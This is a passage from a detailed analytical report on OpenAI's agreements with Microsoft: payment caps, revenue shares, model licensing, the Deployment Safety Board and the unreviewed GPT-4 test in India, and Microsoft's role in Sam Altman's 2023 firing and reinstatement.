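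Microsoft invested directly in OpenAI's operating company, so this agreement did not govern its stake. But in its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had described similar terms for every investor and said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received "reduced or zero payouts". If Microsoft accepted the same terms in 2023, OpenAI could have paused for years without defaulting. Microsoft's target would have kept growing, but this would have mattered only once there was money to distribute.

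According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in two later funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates. Such a term makes delay costly because the company must find the cash if it misses the date. No report describes a similar term in Microsoft's agreements.

### Two revenue shares

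A revenue share is simpler than a profit cap because the company pays a percentage of its sales as they come in, whether or not it makes a profit. OpenAI's sales were more than $20 billion in 2025, so a 20 percent share would have been about $4 billion. If OpenAI had withdrawn a product that brought in $5 billion a year, it would have paid Microsoft $1 billion less, so Microsoft would have absorbed a fifth of the lost sales.

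The share did leave OpenAI with less money. Because the 20 percent came out of sales before OpenAI paid for its computers, the company needed $1.25 billion in sales to cover each $1 billion of costs. Keeping less of its income would have left it with smaller reserves for a pause, so the share may have made OpenAI somewhat more dependent on new investors.

Until April 2026 Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. The Irish Times describes the payment as a share of Microsoft's sales of access to ChatGPT on its own servers, probably a looser description of the same arrangement. Neither company has published the amounts.

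If OpenAI's board had held back a new model, Microsoft could have kept selling the older ones and paying OpenAI its share, which would have made the delay slightly less costly. Microsoft stopped making those payments in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but with a cap.

### The $38 billion cap

The companies did not announce the size of the cap. The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, a Reuters story (Palyekar, 2026). Reuters could not verify the figure. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI's payments would reach the cap after $190 billion in sales.

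Sources also disagree about whether the cap covers the whole period or each year. Microsoft's announcement and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* both use the phrase "a total cap". Quartz, relaying a CNBC source, also reported a cap on total payments. But a person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that the cap was "likely to be an annual arrangement". The companies' wording deserves more weight than one source's hedged account. A total cap with a smaller yearly limit would fit all these accounts, but nobody has reported such an arrangement.

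The difference matters because an annual cap of $38 billion would limit OpenAI's payments only in a year when it sold more than $190 billion, over nine times its 2025 sales. A total cap of the same size could take effect much sooner. If OpenAI's sales grew at a steady rate from $20 billion in 2025 to the $280 billion it hopes for in 2030, and the cap counted payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would reach it around the end of 2028. Without a cap, it would pay Microsoft about $127 billion from 2026 through 2030.

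If OpenAI slowed down and its sales stayed at $30 billion a year, it would sell $150 billion over the five years and pay Microsoft $30 billion, so Microsoft would never collect the last $8 billion. OpenAI would owe Microsoft nothing on any sales that a delay pushed beyond 2030. Under these terms, delay would reduce the total OpenAI pays Microsoft. That could change if OpenAI had also promised a minimum payment, but no report mentions one.

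A cap on total payments also gives Microsoft less reason to care about speed in the long run. Microsoft earns 20 cents on every dollar of OpenAI's sales until the cap is reached. After that it earns nothing more from the revenue share, although it would still benefit as a shareholder and as a seller of cloud services. Palyekar notes that the cap could help OpenAI appeal to investors as it prepares to go public. Those investors would benefit from revenue growth that OpenAI no longer has to share with Microsoft.

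### Pressure outside the contracts

In 2019 OpenAI hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of the deal they were discussing. He wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and he wanted Microsoft to be enthusiastic about investing again. The companies closed the deal the next month.

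In the email, Altman volunteered to make Microsoft money quickly, though no contract obliged him to. If the nonprofit's board wanted OpenAI to put off commercial products until it had built safe AGI, its chief executive was offering the opposite. He may have been flattering an investor during negotiations, and the email does not show which terms he was willing to change.

The clearest case of funding depending on sales dates from 2022. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the most cited goal inside the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify an investment of up to $10 billion. In her deposition, Murati confirmed that Altman had told her it was important "to receive Microsoft's continued investments". OpenAI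 expanded its sales effort and its business for corporate customers.

This evidence is better on what OpenAI's staff believed than on what Microsoft demanded, because Murati was repeating Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said. Altman might have made the condition sound firmer than it was, since a demand from the main investor could help him get researchers to work on products. Microsoft may only have wanted to check that customers would pay for the technology, as most investors would before putting in $10 billion. The target was modest for a company that, according to GeekWire, had $2 billion in revenue the following year.

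The target probably affected OpenAI's priorities more than the yearly increase in Microsoft's return did. The increase would have cost the nonprofit money in the 2030s, while missing the target might have lost OpenAI its next investment within months. A board that wanted to hold back a product in 2022 would have had to consider that risk, even though no contract required OpenAI to earn anything.

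In mid-January 2023, days before Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI planned to start a paid subscription for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said OpenAI could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that "getting this in place sooner is best". Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers had signed up. None had, because legal issues had delayed the launch. OpenAI began charging $20 a month on 1 February.

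These messages are fairly weak evidence that Microsoft was pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT, which is how GeekWire presents them. Altman asked for Nadella's opinion, and the delay over legal issues had no reported consequences. ChatGPT was already public, so the question was about charging for it, not releasing it. Altman's own reason for hurrying was that OpenAI had run out of computing capacity and was turning away millions of people. A subscription would let it serve those who would pay.

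OpenAI had many reasons of its own to grow, including its employees' capped stakes in the profits. Quartz reported that OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April 2026 internal memo that the original terms with Microsoft had limited the company's ability to reach corporate customers.

Microsoft could have lost its whole investment, as Nadella stressed in court, and that risk explains a lot about the terms. He said Microsoft had also spent heavily beyond the $13 billion to support OpenAI's work. Investors in risky companies normally expect a higher return for a longer wait, and a cap that never rose would have given Microsoft more reason to hurry OpenAI. But the risk does not explain why so little went to the nonprofit before the investors had received everything they were due. OpenAI could have promised the nonprofit a larger fixed share from the start, though Microsoft might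 then have wanted a higher cap or invested less.

OpenAI has delayed products under these payment terms. Zico Kolter, a director who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has opposed OpenAI's restructuring. A short delay to one model is a much easier test of the terms than a pause of a year or more, because the company can keep selling its other products.

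### What would settle it

Reading the payment section of the 2023 agreement would settle most of the remaining questions about the written terms. The most important is whether Microsoft could ever have forced OpenAI to distribute profits. If it could, the yearly increases would have threatened the company's cash as well as the nonprofit's remainder. The section should also show whether the 20 percent applied to the whole target or only to the unpaid part, and whether every investor received it. Schizer described the agreement's figures in detail at the trial, so Musk's lawyers evidently know a good deal about its terms.

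The schedule for the $10 billion would show how much leverage Microsoft kept after signing. At the end of September 2025, Microsoft had yet to pay $1.4 billion of its $13 billion. If it could withhold an instalment because sales were poor or a model was late, the 2022 target would look like the start of a regular practice of tying payments to results. If the instalments were due on fixed dates, Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's priorities would have been strongest before each deal and much weaker afterwards. But Windows Central put OpenAI's loss for that quarter alone at $11.5 billion, so OpenAI was never far from needing another deal.

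The best evidence about the 2022 target would be what Nadella and Scott wrote to Altman about the $100 million. Minutes of the nonprofit's board meetings from that year would show whether the directors knew that Microsoft's next investment was said to depend on the target.

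## Could OpenAI withhold technology that Microsoft had licensed?

For most of the partnership, OpenAI could probably keep a model from the public but not from Microsoft. Microsoft had a licence to the models, and by 2023 a few of its teams had copies of at least one of them. The nonprofit's board could order OpenAI to stop developing new technology, but no known contract term let it take back what Microsoft already had. The board's position seems to have improved since April 2026, when the licence became non-exclusive and OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of its newest research.

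The companies described the licence in some detail in October 2025 and more briefly in April 2026. The main evidence for earlier versions is the ruling in Musk's case, short announcements and press reports, so the conclusions about 2023 are less certain.

### How the licence changed

Microsoft first licensed individual models. Under the 2019 agreement, only Microsoft could sell one of them for a year, and in 2020 it licensed GPT-3 exclusively. Other companies could still use GPT-3 because OpenAI kept selling access to developers, but the exclusive licence probably stopped them from having their own copy. A copy consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has the weights and the right code can run the model without asking its developer.

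By 2023 Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology in Bing, Azure, Office and Windows. Only a few Microsoft teams had the code and weights of OpenAI's model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Lokmat Times. This access mattered to the nonprofit as much as the wording of the licence, because if the board had told Microsoft to stop using a model, Microsoft could have kept running it during the legal dispute.

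In October 2025, OpenAI published a much clearer description, which separated Research IP from everything else. The table compares that description with what the companies have disclosed about the April 2026 terms.

| Technology | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products, including weights, architecture (the model's design) and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, non-exclusive |
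| Research IP: confidential development methods, and models meant only for research or internal use | Until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not in the announcement; OpenAI told the press it was winding down transfers |
| Data-centre hardware and software | Microsoft kept its rights; no separate end date | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's consumer devices | Outside the licence | Not mentioned |

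Microsoft could run OpenAI's models and fine-tune them (train them further for a particular use) until the end of 2032, but its rights to the methods for making new models would expire at least two years earlier.

In the text that both companies published, Microsoft wrote that its licence continues "through 2032" and "will now be non-exclusive". This means that OpenAI could license its models to others straight away, and that Microsoft has no published right to them after 2032. Neither company has explained whether Microsoft would then have to stop using models it already had. The Irish Times, carrying the Financial Times report, wrote that Microsoft would retain a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the companies' own wording is the safer guide. At the end of October 2026, Infobae was still describing the April agreement as the current one.

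### Keeping a finished model from Microsoft

If the board had decided that a finished model was too dangerous to release, Microsoft would still have had rights to it under the October 2025 terms, because OpenAI's definition of Research IP included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Keeping the model inside OpenAI would only have shortened those rights, which would have ended in 2030 instead of 2032, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

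The published terms don't show what Microsoft could do with an internal model. Microsoft may have had the right to study the model but not to sell it, in which case the board could still have kept it from the public. But the board would have been relying on Microsoft as well as OpenAI to safeguard a dangerous system.

Only one of the October terms mentions safety. Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not explain what these were or who would decide whether they were adequate. The board had a strong power to withhold a model if OpenAI could refuse to hand it over until satisfied with the guardrails, but very little if Microsoft could meet the condition with its own safety process. The condition covered only models made after AGI, so it would not have applied to an earlier system that was dangerous for a narrower reason, such as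 skill at breaking into computers.

The April 2026 change may be more useful to a cautious board. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would no longer transfer "frontier research IP other than what is necessary for Microsoft to commercialise". If OpenAI still classes internal models as Research IP, it could keep a model from Microsoft by not offering it to customers, because Microsoft would not need a model that was not for sale. This is an inference from two statements made six months apart. Microsoft's announcement does not mention the wind-down of these transfers, which has no published end date.

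The board would also have to withhold the model completely. If OpenAI let a few vetted customers use it, for instance to find security flaws, Microsoft could argue that the model was now a product covered by its licence.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

After handing over a model, OpenAI could still influence its use through a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described the board in the policies it prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff then prepared documents on the model's risks, including the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. Microsoft also did its own safety review of each finished product.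 It listed GPT-4 among the models that had been through the joint process.

Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without that review. The first detailed account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher interviewed by Roose (2024) for the New York Times. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

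Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The New Zealand Herald's copy of the article still carries only that denial. After publication, he confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. Microsoft said it learned of the GPT-4 trial only "after more research", so it may not have had good records of where it was using OpenAI's unreleased model.

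At Musk's trial, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell agreed that Microsoft had deployed the model before the safety board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch article. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that the companies needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had not been open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The article lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

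The New Yorker also reported that McCauley heard about the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, Windows Central reported. Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI advised against the test but that its leaders did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Madhyamam wrongly dates Microsoft's admission to after the New Yorker article of April 2026, when Microsoft had already made it to the New York Times.

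It is unclear what users in India saw. Fortune (2023) reported that some of them seem to have encountered the chatbot's disturbing behaviour months before it made the front page in America. But Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models", so some of the strange replies may have come from older technology.

Microsoft confirmed the basic facts against its own interest, so they are well established. They show that Microsoft could put an unreleased OpenAI model into a public product without waiting for the joint review. They are much weaker evidence that Microsoft would have released a model OpenAI considered dangerous, because the trial was small and the safety board later approved it.

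OpenAI's warnings about the wider release of Bing are closer to a real disagreement. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes OpenAI warning Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI may have had no right to stop the release, or it may have chosen not to use that right against a company that was about to invest another $10 billion.

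In either case, the nonprofit's directors were poorly positioned to intervene. The safety board was a joint board of the two companies, and the nonprofit is not known to have had a vote on it or a right to hear about its cases. At least one director learned only after the test had begun that Microsoft was using the model.

### If OpenAI stopped, could Microsoft carry on?

If the board ordered OpenAI to stop training new models, Microsoft could keep its existing products running. In 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, Nadella told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability". According to The American Bazaar (2026), he said at the trial that he had been trying to reassure customers they could count on Microsoft. He had reason to exaggerate in 2023, when customers were nervous, and to play the remark down in 2026, when Microsoft was a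 defendant. But even his later explanation supports the claim that Microsoft could have kept selling products built on OpenAI's technology.

A board that stopped for safety reasons would care more about whether Microsoft could train the next, more powerful model. In 2023 that was doubtful. Microsoft had turned to OpenAI because its own language models were behind, and rights to OpenAI's methods would not have replaced the people who developed them. Nadella may have meant that Microsoft could hire those people, but he would have had to persuade them to come.

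In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that Microsoft had previously agreed not to. The announcement does not show when this ban began, what counted as pursuing AGI, or whether Microsoft would still have been bound if OpenAI had shut down or broken its own side of the agreement.

If it held, the ban on Microsoft building AGI was probably the most useful term in the agreements for a board that wanted to pause. A laboratory that stops for safety reasons has to worry that another company will take over its work, and Microsoft was the company best placed to do so. However, the ban depended on the same vague idea of AGI as the AGI clause, so Microsoft could have trained a much better chatbot and maintained that it was nowhere near AGI.

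The October 2025 agreement replaced the ban with limits on computing. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models are "subject to compute thresholds" that are "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. OpenAI published no figure and did not explain whether a threshold is a maximum or a point at which other conditions apply. If it was a maximum set at, say, ten times the computing used for the best models of 2025, Microsoft could have used several times as much computing as any of them without reaching the limit.

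The thresholds also did not apply to models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's technology. They applied only until AGI was declared, so OpenAI would have freed Microsoft from them by declaring it. The October terms also gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI, which it could then have developed further with no announced limit on computing. That would have been a strange result for a board worried about a race to build ever more powerful systems.

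The April 2026 announcement does not mention the thresholds, so they may have lapsed with the AGI clause or continued unchanged. They probably matter less each year. In June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described Microsoft developing its own advanced models now that it was free to compete with OpenAI directly. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also fell, from about 27 percent after the restructuring to 24 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae. The stake is still valuable, so Microsoft would lose money if OpenAI stopped, but it has more to gain from continuing by itself than it did in 2023.

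A pause by OpenAI would achieve less under the later terms than under the 2023 ones. In 2023, a pause might have temporarily halted the most advanced work at both companies. After October 2025, Microsoft could legally have used OpenAI's methods to continue that work, at least up to the thresholds. If OpenAI has been carrying out the wind-down since April 2026, those methods should become less useful to Microsoft as they age.

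### Helping a safer project

The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI and will assist it instead. No known licence term prevented OpenAI from keeping the first half of that promise. It could also have assisted the project with advice or staff time. But its most valuable help would be its models and the methods behind them, and until April 2026 Microsoft had exclusive rights to at least some of these. No published term deals with the Charter's promise, so what follows is inferred from the general terms.

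Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI probably needed Microsoft's permission to give a model to a rival laboratory. A company that has granted an exclusive licence to its technology normally can't grant the same rights to anyone else. OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft's exclusive rights covered only selling the technology, and that the laboratory would use it for safety work. Whether the argument would have succeeded depends on how the contract defined those rights. The 2019 agreement gives a reason for doubt, because it stopped OpenAI from making one model open source while Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell it, even though open release is not a sale.

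OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's permission, because the AGI clause took effect too late and the purple box in investors' paperwork did not cover Microsoft's rights as a licensee. That permission might have been hard to get. If the leading project had belonged to Google, OpenAI would have been asking to give Microsoft's biggest competitor in AI technology that Microsoft had paid for. The Charter's promise typically applies within about two years of AGI, and a long negotiation or a lawsuit could have used up much of that time. But a project that close to AGI might not need OpenAI's models at all. In that case, most of the benefit would come from OpenAI leaving the race, which didn't require Microsoft's consent.

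The October 2025 terms loosened these restrictions only a little. Microsoft kept exclusive rights until AGI. OpenAI could develop some products jointly with others, but it is not clear that helping to build AGI safely would count as joint product development. OpenAI also gained the right to publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", but it did not describe the criteria. Publishing a model would have helped careless projects as much as careful ones. The criteria may also well have excluded the most capable models, in which case OpenAI could not have shared those models this way.

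Microsoft's licence has been non-exclusive since April 2026, so it should no longer stop OpenAI from licensing its models and products to anyone else, including another laboratory. But Microsoft's rights still cover OpenAI's models through 2032. If OpenAI joined the safer project and the AGI they built together counted partly as OpenAI's model, Microsoft could claim the right to use it. A cautious project might not want to share its most dangerous technology with a large software company in exchange for OpenAI's help.

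OpenAI could reduce that risk by giving its technology to the project and taking nothing back. The project would then own whatever it built, and Microsoft would have no obvious claim to it. This would fit the Charter's promise to assist, but OpenAI's other investors would probably resist giving away its most valuable assets. A full merger would be harder still, because it would raise the question of who had to approve it.

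### The missing contract terms

Most of the uncertainty comes from a few sections of the 2023, 2025 and 2026 agreements. The most important is the licence grant, which should show whether OpenAI had to deliver each new model to Microsoft or only had to let Microsoft use the models it received. If OpenAI had no duty to deliver, the board could have withheld a new model by not sending it. The same section should show whether exclusivity covered every use of the technology or only commercial ones, which would settle the question about the Charter.

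The agreements should also show whether OpenAI could suspend Microsoft's use of a model for safety reasons, and what Microsoft would receive if OpenAI closed or stopped work. Large customers that depend on a supplier's software often arrange to get the source code if the supplier fails. If Microsoft had a similar right, Nadella's remark would look more like a description of the contract than a reassurance. The computing thresholds and the end date for research transfers would show how much of a head start Microsoft would have if OpenAI stopped now.

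The Deployment Safety Board's founding rules would show whether the companies were bound to wait for its approval or had only agreed to consult it. Its records on the India test might show who at OpenAI objected and whether anyone invoked a contractual right to stop the test. Lawyers could ask for some of these documents if Musk's competition claims go ahead, because he is challenging the exclusive licence, among other terms.

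## Could the board act against Microsoft's wishes? The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive without Microsoft's permission, and it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. By the night of 21 November, the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to remove him then left the board. No known contract term forced them to agree. They gave way because most of the staff threatened to resign and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The contracts contributed indirectly by making Microsoft the one employer where OpenAI's researchers could probably have continued much the same work.

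The evidence here is better than for most of the contract terms. It includes text messages and sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) adds an outside view from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which read both companies' internal documents before reaching its decision.

### What the board could do on paper

At the start of November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: three who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora). The board could dismiss Altman without asking anyone, including Microsoft (Confino, 2023). The vote was four to none, according to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site that covered the trial.

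The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used this right, its only formal route onto the board, and gave it up in the 2023 agreements, when it made its largest investment. The CMA does not explain why Microsoft gave it up. A Microsoft director would probably have been outvoted in November 2023, but might have given Microsoft more warning of Altman's firing.

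Toner testified that the directors took no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge.

The firing is still an imperfect test of whether the board could defy Microsoft. The CMA concluded that the dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership or with concerns about Microsoft. The directors reportedly saw Microsoft's unreviewed GPT-4 test in India as a warning sign, but their complaint seems to have been that Altman had not told them about it. They were not trying to pause training, withhold a model or change supplier, any of which would have affected Microsoft's business more directly than replacing the chief executive.

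### From Friday to Tuesday

On the evening of Thursday 16 November the directors told Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. GeekWire found in the court records that she phoned Nadella and Scott on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. At noon in California the board dismissed him and said in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid". It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

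In Microsoft's first public response, Nadella told customers that the company had a long-term agreement with OpenAI that gave it "full access to everything we need" and that it remained committed to Murati and her team (Microsoft, 2023).

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "responsible artificial intelligence", and were ready to register it when the state office opened on Monday. Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". Nadella said in court that a few departures had turned into talk of a new company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band" that had created the technology.

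Microsoft's executives were still working out why the board had acted. Early on Sunday, Scott emailed colleagues their "best understanding", that Sutskever had fallen out with Altman over several issues (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Later that day the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Close to midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, and wrote that he looked forward to working with Shear.

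On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He said he did it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come.

Microsoft calculated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, including pay and the OpenAI equity that employees had been promised but had not yet earned. That was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and about a tenth of Microsoft's annual revenue. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse.

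Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board. The new members were Bret Taylor, who co-founded the software company Sierra, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors

During Tuesday's negotiations, Altman messaged Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask what they thought of possible directors. The court first released these messages with most names blacked out. A version with the names restored came out through Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire described it. The table lists the candidates on whom Microsoft's executives gave a clear opinion.

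| Candidate | Background | Microsoft's view | Joined the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong, strong no" | No |
| Bing Gordon | Games executive, 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "mercurial" and too risky | Yes, until November 2025 |
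| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, later |
| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella suggested her | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith suggested her | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | No |

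Scott listed six more people, including Jeff Weiner, the former head of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Scott also jokingly offered to quit for six months and do the job himself, and Nadella gave that a thumbs down.

Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. This was an ordinary commercial concern for Microsoft, since an OpenAI director might see Microsoft's confidential plans. But the nonprofit might have benefited from a director who knew Google or Amazon well, particularly if it ever wanted to change supplier. Musk's lawyers asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella said that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure "OpenAI doesn't blow up", which was also a judgment about the purpose of the charity's board.

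His main defence, that the board could have ignored his opinion, seems legally correct. Taylor told the court that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one (Luciano-Adams). The CMA found that Altman consulted Microsoft only after the directors had agreed in principle to his return, and that Microsoft's role was "not decisive".

The messages weaken the defence. Before settling on Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, Altman asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" He was negotiating with the directors while holding a job offer from Microsoft for himself and his whole staff. If he turned down a candidate because Nadella disliked her, the directors would have heard the objection from Altman, and it would have been harder to ignore than one from an investor.

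Microsoft appears to have had more power to keep people off the board than to choose its members. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined, although Altman or the directors may also have had doubts about them. Summers was appointed despite Smith's reservations. Of everyone Microsoft's executives suggested or praised, only Desmond-Hellmann was on the board that GeekWire listed in May 2026.

### Which leverage came from the contracts

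Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. A company with no previous connection to OpenAI could also have offered to hire the staff, but Microsoft's contracts affected how good its offer was.

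Microsoft's licence was probably the most important of them. In 2023 Nadella said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He testified that he meant computing power, products such as the Copilot assistant, and the API. Researchers who moved to Microsoft could probably have continued working with the models they had built, on the same computers, while at Google they would have had to start again without those models. The agreements of the time seem to have barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, which might have limited what the new team could do, but there is no sign that the directors raised this.

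The 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee, while Piedmont Exedra describes the ratio as a future right. In either case, OpenAI's staff were familiar with Microsoft as an employer, and Microsoft knew which of them it wanted to hire.

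Computing supply was potentially a much stronger source of leverage. OpenAI had no second cloud provider in November 2023, so Microsoft could have severely damaged the company the board still controlled by withholding capacity. The messages GeekWire described contain no threat to do so, and Nadella publicly promised continued support even after Shear's appointment, but the directors could understand the risk without being threatened. The CMA found that control of OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft a way to exert "significant pressure". It cited a Microsoft strategy document dated 25 August 2023, twelve weeks before the firing, but redacted the document's proposals.

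When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had not yet paid at least $1.4 billion, and probably much more, of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. The payment schedule is not public, so nobody outside the companies knows whether Microsoft could have withheld the rest.

OpenAI's staff and executives also put pressure on the board. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign before Microsoft had even announced its offer. The CMA found that staff and executives organised the letter themselves. Besides loyalty, many had a financial motive, because their shares would have been worth little if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft's plan to match their unvested equity removed the main financial reason for staying.

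The directors also gave the staff and Microsoft little reason to support them. Nadella said that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he put the firing down to jealousy or poor communication. He called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". The remark suited Microsoft, because portraying the board as incompetent made Microsoft's own intervention look responsible. Still, Scott's Sunday email shows that Microsoft's leaders really were guessing at the reasons two days after the firing.

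### The same crisis without the staff revolt, or without Microsoft

If the staff had stayed loyal to the board under the same contracts, Altman and Brockman might have gone to Microsoft with a few colleagues. Microsoft would still have depended on the researchers who remained, and Nadella had already said publicly that he would work with Shear. Microsoft would probably have accepted the change, perhaps after some hard bargaining over the next investment, and the board's decision would most likely have stood. A long pause in training would have been harder for the board to carry out, even with loyal staff, because Microsoft would have been losing the technology it was paying for.

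If the staff had been just as angry but Microsoft had not existed, the directors could probably have held out for longer, though they might have ended up running a much smaller OpenAI. Altman and his allies were already discussing a new company, and recruiters were trying to hire OpenAI's staff. But Altman's group would have needed billions of dollars, enough scarce AI chips to train large models, and new models to replace the ones they left behind, so some of the staff would have hesitated to follow them. The CMA thought that Altman "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support, and Toner's testimony supports that view.

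This second comparison is less reliable, because another large technology company might have made a similar offer. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI would also have been less valuable, with fewer people to lose. Even so, it looks as if the staff revolt was necessary for Altman's return, and Microsoft's offer made the revolt hard to resist.

The directors could have refused to take Altman back. Four of them remained after the board removed him and Brockman, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have outvoted Sutskever when he changed his mind. Instead the board voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, who voted for the reversal, called it "a Hail Mary".

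Sutskever recalled under oath that the executives had warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the Charter, which treats OpenAI as a means of making AGI benefit everyone, and a board that holds it is very hard to threaten with the company's collapse. But once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, the same people would have continued the work after a collapse, inside a listed company and outside any charity's control. That made holding out much less attractive to directors who cared about the mission.

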